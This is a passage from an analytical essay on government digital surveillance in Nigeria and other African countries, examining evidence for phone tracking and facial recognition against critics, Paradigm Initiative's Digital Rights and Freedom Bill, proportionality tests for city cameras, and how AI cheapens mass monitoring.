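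Other cases that researchers cite have similar gaps. The Institute of Development Studies includes the Malawian journalist Gregory Gondwe, who said that police had followed his phone conversations and knew his exact location when they arrested him in April 2022. But it concedes that there is no known technology with which Malawi's police could do this. In Nigeria it cites Solomon Akuma, a pharmacist whom police arrested over a social media post about the president. His arrest was repressive, but an officer could have read the post on any phone. The Nigerian organisation Spaces for Change has collected testimony from 18 people and offered them forensic examination of their devices, according to the newspaper Leadership. Unlike testimony, such an examination can find traces of spyware, but the cases of 18 people who came for help can't show how common the problem is.

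Sesan told Akewushola that PIN had seen Nigerian security agencies rely increasingly on telecom surveillance to identify and arrest activists and journalists. He said governments invest in the name of security, but the systems "are abused for politically motivated surveillance". He pointed to Londa 2025, in which Nigeria fell from fifth place to joint tenth among 29 countries. The arrests are better evidence than the ranking, since a country can drop several places simply because others improve.

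### The case for the tools

Governments have a duty to protect people from kidnappers and armed groups, and a phone is often the best lead. Odeyemi explained that the police's Technical Intelligence Unit could use equipment like Ontrac's to follow kidnappers and locate hostages from the direction of a radio signal. Even PIN acknowledges in its study that extremist groups pose significant threats in West Africa. Cameras can let officers see an attack as it happens and later retrace the attackers' route. Coda Story reported that in Nairobi, Huawei and the telephone company Safaricom promised real-time information to more than 9,000 police officers. A government could add that people would also die if it waited to use these tools until parliament had passed a careful law.

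Roberts told IPS that surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be justified, and Sesan has never opposed all monitoring. Both object to surveillance of the whole population and of government critics.

The argument also leaves out a weakness of phone tracking. Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, has said that criminals escape detection by operating outside the standard telephone networks, as Ozibo reports. A journalist using a SIM card in his own name may therefore be easier to track than a kidnapper. That would explain Akande's complaint that technology police say they lack against terrorists "suddenly became available" for protesters, even if nobody planned the disparity.

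According to the Africa-China Reporting Project, Huawei has supported the case for cameras with official statistics showing that crime in Nairobi fell by 46 percent between 2014 and 2015, the system's first year. The project adds that the trend did not last. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa (part 4 of 6)* notes that reported crime rose in 2017 and 2018 in both Nairobi and Mombasa, the two Kenyan cities with the cameras.

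Neither the fall nor the rise is much evidence of the cameras' effect on crime. Crime changes from year to year for many reasons, and reported crime also depends on how many victims go to the police. More victims may do so if they expect the police to have footage. A fair test would compare districts that received cameras with similar districts that did not, before and after installation. No such study of an African system is known.

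The 2026 IDS study found "little evidence" that digital surveillance reduces overall crime in its 11 countries, although the systems had been running for five to ten years. Court records did not show a significant number of prosecutions that relied on the footage. These findings don't prove that the cameras are ineffective. Police may, for example, use a recording to find a suspect who is then convicted on other evidence. But governments and suppliers hold the data that could demonstrate a benefit, and they have spent an average of $240 million per country. Their failure to show a convincing benefit after so many years and so much spending counts against them.

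### Facial recognition

Sesan's claim about imports is well supported, as is the claim that Nigerian police track critics, at least through call records. There is much less evidence that governments use facial recognition against critics, even though the largest recent spending has been on cameras.

In IPS's *AI* (2026), an interview with CIVICUS, Wakabi said that authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use AI-powered surveillance, including facial recognition, to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. In their March statement, the researchers were more cautious about Zimbabwe, writing that government critics "fear" that facial recognition is used to target them. That fear may be well founded, but it is not evidence that a facial recognition match led to an arrest.

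In Mozambique, the researchers found smart cameras in places where the opposition is concentrated. This is some evidence of political targeting, but the cameras might also be there because those places are crowded or have more crime. A comparison with equally busy districts that support the government would help separate the two explanations.

Wakabi said that activists and journalists are less willing to attend protests when they know that cameras could identify them. This chilling effect does not depend on whether the software works. A log of the faces police searched for could show whether they have used it to pick out protesters, but according to Wakabi even parliaments rarely learn who has access to the data.

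## What limits does he want, and would they work?

In 2013 Sesan asked Nigeria to put laws, checks and balances in place before it monitored anyone's communications. PIN then tried to set out those limits, first in a charter and later in a bill. Parliament passed the bill, but the president refused to sign it, and legislators were still reviewing a new draft in November 2025.

### A charter and a bill

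On 20 September 2013, PIN brought bloggers, lawyers, activists and technology experts together in Abuja to draft a charter for internet freedom. Its main subjects were surveillance and lawful interception, data privacy, internet access, and freedom of expression and association. PIN reported that November that most of the invited officials and companies did not come.

PIN and its partners in the NetRights Coalition conceived the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill in the same year and finished drafting it in 2015, according to CJID's *House of Reps Passes Digital Rights Bill*. Chukwuemeka Ujam, a member of the House of Representatives, introduced it in April 2016. In *Status of Surveillance in Nigeria*, a 2017 policy brief from Paradigm Initiative, Tomiwa Ilori praised this early version's section on surveillance for combining surveillance with transparency. The section made exceptions for cases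 in which the state could not immediately disclose its activities, such as a threat to someone's life.

Ilori also wanted the government to describe security purchases in its budget in as much detail as possible. The 2017 budget listed "Purchase of FinFisher Equipment", but other entries from 2016 and 2017 had names like "Develop All Eye Project" and "Stravinsky Project". He proposed that a committee drawn from all parts of society write a national guideline on how agencies use surveillance equipment and who monitors them.

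Detailed budgets would cost little, and Sesan's best evidence against the Elbit contract came from a budget. But an agency that dislikes publicity can choose a vaguer name for its next project, so someone outside the agency, such as a parliamentary committee sworn to secrecy, would have to see the contract. Ilori's committee would have had less power, since he gave it a guideline to write but no authority to stop a purchase.

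### The president's refusal

The House passed the bill on 19 December 2017 and the Senate passed it on 13 March 2018, according to Techpoint Africa. The National Assembly then took almost eleven months to send it to President Muhammadu Buhari, who declined to sign it. ITREALMS's *Buhari refuses to sign digital rights* (2019) quotes his letter, which the Senate heard on 20 March 2019. Buhari thought the bill covered too many technical subjects, none of them in depth. He also objected that other bills before the National Assembly already covered some of these subjects.

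Sesan called the refusal a setback but said the coalition's efforts "are not a lost cause". His colleague Boye Adegoke found it strange to reject a bill because it might conflict with proposals that parliament had not passed. He was right, since those proposals might never have become law.

The complaint about breadth is fairer. The *Digital Rights and Freedom Bill 2019*, from Nigeria's House of Representatives, contains rules on inheriting passwords, blocking websites for copyright reasons, certificates for online courses and teacher training. It has no section on surveillance. Section 10, where Ilori had found the surveillance rules, protects students' privacy instead. This text returned to the House as HB 98 after Buhari refused to sign the bill, but it ends with a note of the December 2017 vote, so the version he refused probably had much the same wording. In Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria's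 president refused to sign its digital rights bill, what happens now?*, Adegoke said that the bill dealt with surveillance and interception only where they affected constitutional rights.

The protections that remained are mostly in section 3:

- A company needs a court warrant before it hands over private data, and the person concerned must learn of the request.
- Private companies that hold citizens' data must publish how often the government asks for it and what it asks for.
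- An authority that limits someone's privacy must have express legal power to do so, must make a specific decision, and must respect necessity and proportionality.

Under section 16, any person or organisation can go to court to enforce the bill, and the court can award damages. This matters for secret surveillance because the targets often do not know they have a case.

The warrant rule would have helped the journalists whom police traced through their friends' call records, if the courts applied it to telephone companies. It would do less against an agency that owns interception equipment, because the agency does not need a company's help. The notice rule does not let police delay the notice, so a suspected kidnapper would learn that they had requested his data. The text also does not require an agency to get approval or publish a contract before it buys equipment, although this was the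 aim of Sesan's 2013 campaign.

A revised version later reached the House as HB 1739. According to MyJoyOnline's *Nigerian Digital Rights and Freedom Bill reintroduced*, Sesan said PIN had first studied why Buhari refused, and that government, civil society and companies had contributed to the new text.

The last known step was a retreat in Lagos on 21 and 22 November 2025, where PIN and two partner organisations reviewed the draft bill with legislators. Paradigm Initiative's *Legislators' Retreat on Strengthening Nigeria's Digital Future through Rights-Based Legislation* (2026) records that the participants agreed to align it with the Data Protection Act and the Cybercrimes Act. Consistent laws are easier to enforce, but police have used the Cybercrimes Act against journalists, so alignment with that act could also weaken the bill.

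Because a binding law is difficult to obtain, Paradigm Initiative's *Assessing the Need for a National Action Plan on Digital Rights* (2025) considers a government plan as a substitute. A plan would be quicker to adopt, but a citizen could not normally sue a police force for ignoring it.

### Testing a city's cameras

Human rights lawyers judge surveillance by its legality, necessity and proportionality. It must rest on a clear law, be needed for a legitimate aim, and intrude no more than that aim requires. PIN's bill uses the same test, and section 45 of Nigeria's constitution has a similar one.

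Suppose that a city puts cameras on its main streets and uses facial recognition to compare everyone who passes with a police watchlist.

**Legality.** The city first needs a law, because the system interferes with a right. Nigeria's Court of Appeal has ruled that the constitutional right to privacy covers personal information, according to Avocats Sans Frontières France's *The State of Digital Rights in Nigeria* (2026), and this surely includes a record of where a named person walked. A general police power to prevent crime would not be enough, because the law has to be precise enough for people to foresee how the state may treat them. It should specify whose faces police may put on the list, who may search the recordings and when the operator must delete them. Most of the 11 countries in the 2026 IDS study would fail this requirement, since almost none has a dedicated law on public cameras,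 facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update.

Finding kidnappers is a legitimate aim, but to prove the system necessary, the city must also show that it helps to find them and that a less intrusive method would not work. The city could instead use ordinary cameras and have officers watch the recordings only after someone reports a crime, or it could search for one named suspect in one district for a few days. It would need evidence that these methods had failed or were bound to fail. There is also little evidence that the known African systems have had any benefit.

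Even a useful system can be disproportionate, depending on how many innocent people it affects and how many mistakes it makes. For example, cameras might scan a million faces a day, ten of them belonging to people on the watchlist. If the software recognises nine of the ten but wrongly matches one in every 1,000 other people, it produces about 1,000 false alerts and nine correct ones, so more than 99 percent of alerts point to the wrong person. If it wrongly matches only one in 100,000, there are about ten false alerts, and roughly half of all alerts are correct.

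These numbers are invented, but they show why a city should publish its error rate before it lets officers act on a match. People also need a way to complain. ADF reports that the IDS researchers found that none of the 11 countries offers adequate redress for errors.

Better software would solve only part of the problem. A system that never made a mistake would be safer for someone who resembles a kidnapper, but it would put people who attend an opposition rally in more danger, because police could identify all of them with confidence.

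Deleting non-matching faces within a second would remove much of the intrusion, and the city could argue that the scanning then harms nobody. But passers-by could not check that the faces were deleted, and officials could change the watchlist or the deletion rule the next day. The network might pass the test if a judge had to approve each name and an outside inspector could read the log of searches, but it would fail if it scanned everyone indefinitely under rules that the police wrote themselves.

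Wakabi similarly told CIVICUS in a 2026 interview that the surveillance of public spaces in the 11 countries was not legal, necessary or proportionate to the aim of security. He added that Senegal and Zambia had invested heavily in it although they face a relatively low threat of terrorism. But his judgement covers all 11 countries at once, and a government might want cameras to deal with other crimes.

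### What AI changes

Without AI, a camera network mostly collects and stores recordings, and people have to watch them to find anything. Mutuma (2025) makes this distinction in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, noting that AI finds patterns automatically and far faster than a human analyst. If following one person around the clock takes six officers working in shifts, following a thousand people takes 6,000 officers, but with facial recognition the police can instead add a thousand names to a list.

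The cost of labour used to limit surveillance even where the law did not. A government with few officers had to choose its targets, and most critics were not worth the effort of watching. AI weakens this limit, although officers still have to check alerts and make arrests.

The low cost of adding targets with AI also affects Sesan's demand for checks before a purchase. When each new target costs money, a parliament that controls the budget has some control over how many people the police watch. Once the police own an AI system, adding another person costs almost nothing, so controlling the budget gives parliament little information about how the system is used. The rules on individual searches then matter more than the vote on the contract.

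Mutuma, who teaches law at the University of Nairobi, argues that AI surveillance can help reduce terrorism and other crimes, and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks if governments deal with the concerns it raises. But he also finds that African states have adopted the equipment without the necessary protections.

### What Sesan has said about AI

Sesan has spoken about AI several times, but mostly about its role in disinformation and elections. In 2025 he told CIVICUS that people can easily use it to spread false and divisive content "to manipulate or intimidate citizens". At Open Data Day 2026 he described how AI systems analyse social media posts, search histories and locations so that political groups can send voters targeted messages. He also warned of deepfakes, which are fake videos or recordings of real people. Nigeria Info's *AI Could Shape Future Elections and Spread Misinformation*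 reports that he urged governments and civil society to develop clear rules for AI, particularly during elections.

This is his only known call for AI rules. The profiling he described uses some of the same data as police surveillance, but its purpose is to win votes.

His statement of May 2026 is closer to the subject. Okonji, in *How Paradigm Initiative Shaped Digital Rights Inclusion across Africa in 2025*, quotes him as saying that governments had sped up the rollout of digital infrastructure while too often "sidelining the rights frameworks that should govern it". This extends his 2013 complaint to the whole continent. "Digital infrastructure" could include smart cameras, but it could equally mean identity systems or broadband, and he did not mention AI.

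The specific demands come from Wakabi, who wants legal restrictions on facial recognition and an independent human rights assessment before a government introduces a new system. Sesan's other recent appearances add little. Civic Hive's *West Africa CivicTech Network at DRIF26*, an account of PIN's Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum in Abidjan in 2026, mentions only his advice to combine data with storytelling. No remark of his on AI surveillance at the UN Internet Governance Forum is known.

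### Laws that legalise abuse

Bulelani Jili, an assistant professor at Georgetown University, warned in March 2026 that under any such proposal, a government could claim to have regulated its surveillance systems and then present them as legitimate. According to iAfrica, he also said that states have often legalised online surveillance through laws that end up criminalising ordinary people for their posts.

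Sesan had made a similar point the year before, when he told CIVICUS that governments were passing laws that "effectively legalise human rights violations". In his May 2026 statement he complained that parliaments had passed new cybercrime laws "in the dead of night". So he does not treat a new law as progress in itself.

Nigeria's experience since 2013 supports Jili. Sesan complained that year that the country had no data privacy law and no legal provision for interception. It now has both, but the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian organisation, wants the government to withdraw the Lawful Interception of Communications Regulations of 2019. It argues that the regulations themselves set up a mass surveillance regime (Akintaro, 2026, *SERAP*).

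The Data Protection Act of 2023 is a better law, but the regulator enforces it unevenly. Avocats Sans Frontières France, which works with PIN on the digital rights bill, found that the regulator had fined the television company MultiChoice 766.2 million naira. It also investigated the National Identity Management Commission in March 2024, after websites sold citizens' identity numbers, but announced no comparable penalty. The regulator does not publish detailed reports of its investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commission deserved a similar penalty.

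Even PIN's bill has the weakness that Jili describes. Section 13 of HB 98 would punish online hate speech with at least a year in prison or a fine of at least one million naira. The bill forbids officials to use concern about hate speech to discourage legitimate debate, but a police officer who wants to arrest a blogger may ignore that rule and apply only section 13. Section 14 would also let the National Human Rights Commission exempt someone from liability "on the basis of national interest", the ground security agencies usually rely on.

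Still, Jili's warning does not refute the demand for law first. The Nigerian government bought the Elbit system without waiting for a law to make it look legitimate, so withholding legislation would not have stopped the purchase. A law also gives critics something to use in court. Avocats Sans Frontières France reports that complaints and lawsuits over personal data have increased since the 2023 act. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act violated the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and Nigeria amended the section in 2024. SERAP went back to the court in 2025, saying the authorities still use the amended law to stifle free speech.

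Jili himself wrote in the abstract of Jili (2022), in *Africa*, that governments must legislate to prevent abuses of civil rights. His later warning is best read as an objection to weak laws. It applies most strongly to laws that give an agency new powers in return for vague promises, and much less to laws that forbid a practice, such as using facial recognition at a peaceful protest, because a government gains no legitimacy from doing what its own law bans.

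Sesan already allowed for this in 2013, when he asked for "appropriate laws, checks and balances". But his slogan of law first emphasizes timing, and events since then suggest that timing matters less than whether anyone can refuse the security agencies. A judge could do so by rejecting a warrant, or a regulator by fining a ministry. Secrecy makes this harder. Ridwan Oloyede of the AI Skills and Compute Africa Foundation, a policy think tank, told Amzat that people learn of surveillance only when they become its victims, because "the whole operation is shrouded in secrecy".

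### Other remedies

Abolishing mass surveillance, or refusing to fund it, would avoid Jili's problem because no law would have to authorise it. It would also be hard to reverse quietly, since a government would have to buy the equipment again. Sesan is not known to have asked for either. He and Oluwafemi wanted the government to annul the Elbit contract, and Ilori wrote in 2017 that the money would do more good in projects that improve people's lives. But all three accepted lawful surveillance. Abolition would not remove the call records that Nigerian police have used against journalists, because telephone companies keep them for billing.

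Wakabi wants the states that export surveillance technology, and the donors that finance it, to impose stricter conditions. The main advantage of such conditions is that they do not depend on the goodwill of the government buying the technology. European or American export controls could stop a sale of spyware, but they would do little about cameras, which come mostly from China. There is no known statement by Sesan on export controls.

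He is clearer about companies. He told CIVICUS that technology companies "must be held accountable for enabling human rights abuses", and that they have obligations under United Nations human rights frameworks. He was speaking of social media platforms, not the firms that sell cameras or interception equipment, but the argument extends easily to them. The main UN text, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, does not legally bind companies, so making them liable would take national legislation. In Nigeria, that legislation would have to go through the same parliament and president who have yet to enact PIN's bill.

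Sesan's immediate remedy is self-protection, which activists can practise without any government's permission. He wants civil society groups to give young activists digital security training, secure platforms for reporting abuses, and VPNs (virtual private networks), which encrypt internet traffic and hide from the local provider which sites a user visits. He also wants them to document every violation, because lawyers and campaigners need evidence.

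But a VPN does not remove a phone's location from the network's records or stop spyware already on the device. It also does not keep people from being recognised on camera, and a protester who covers her face may attract the attention she wants to avoid.
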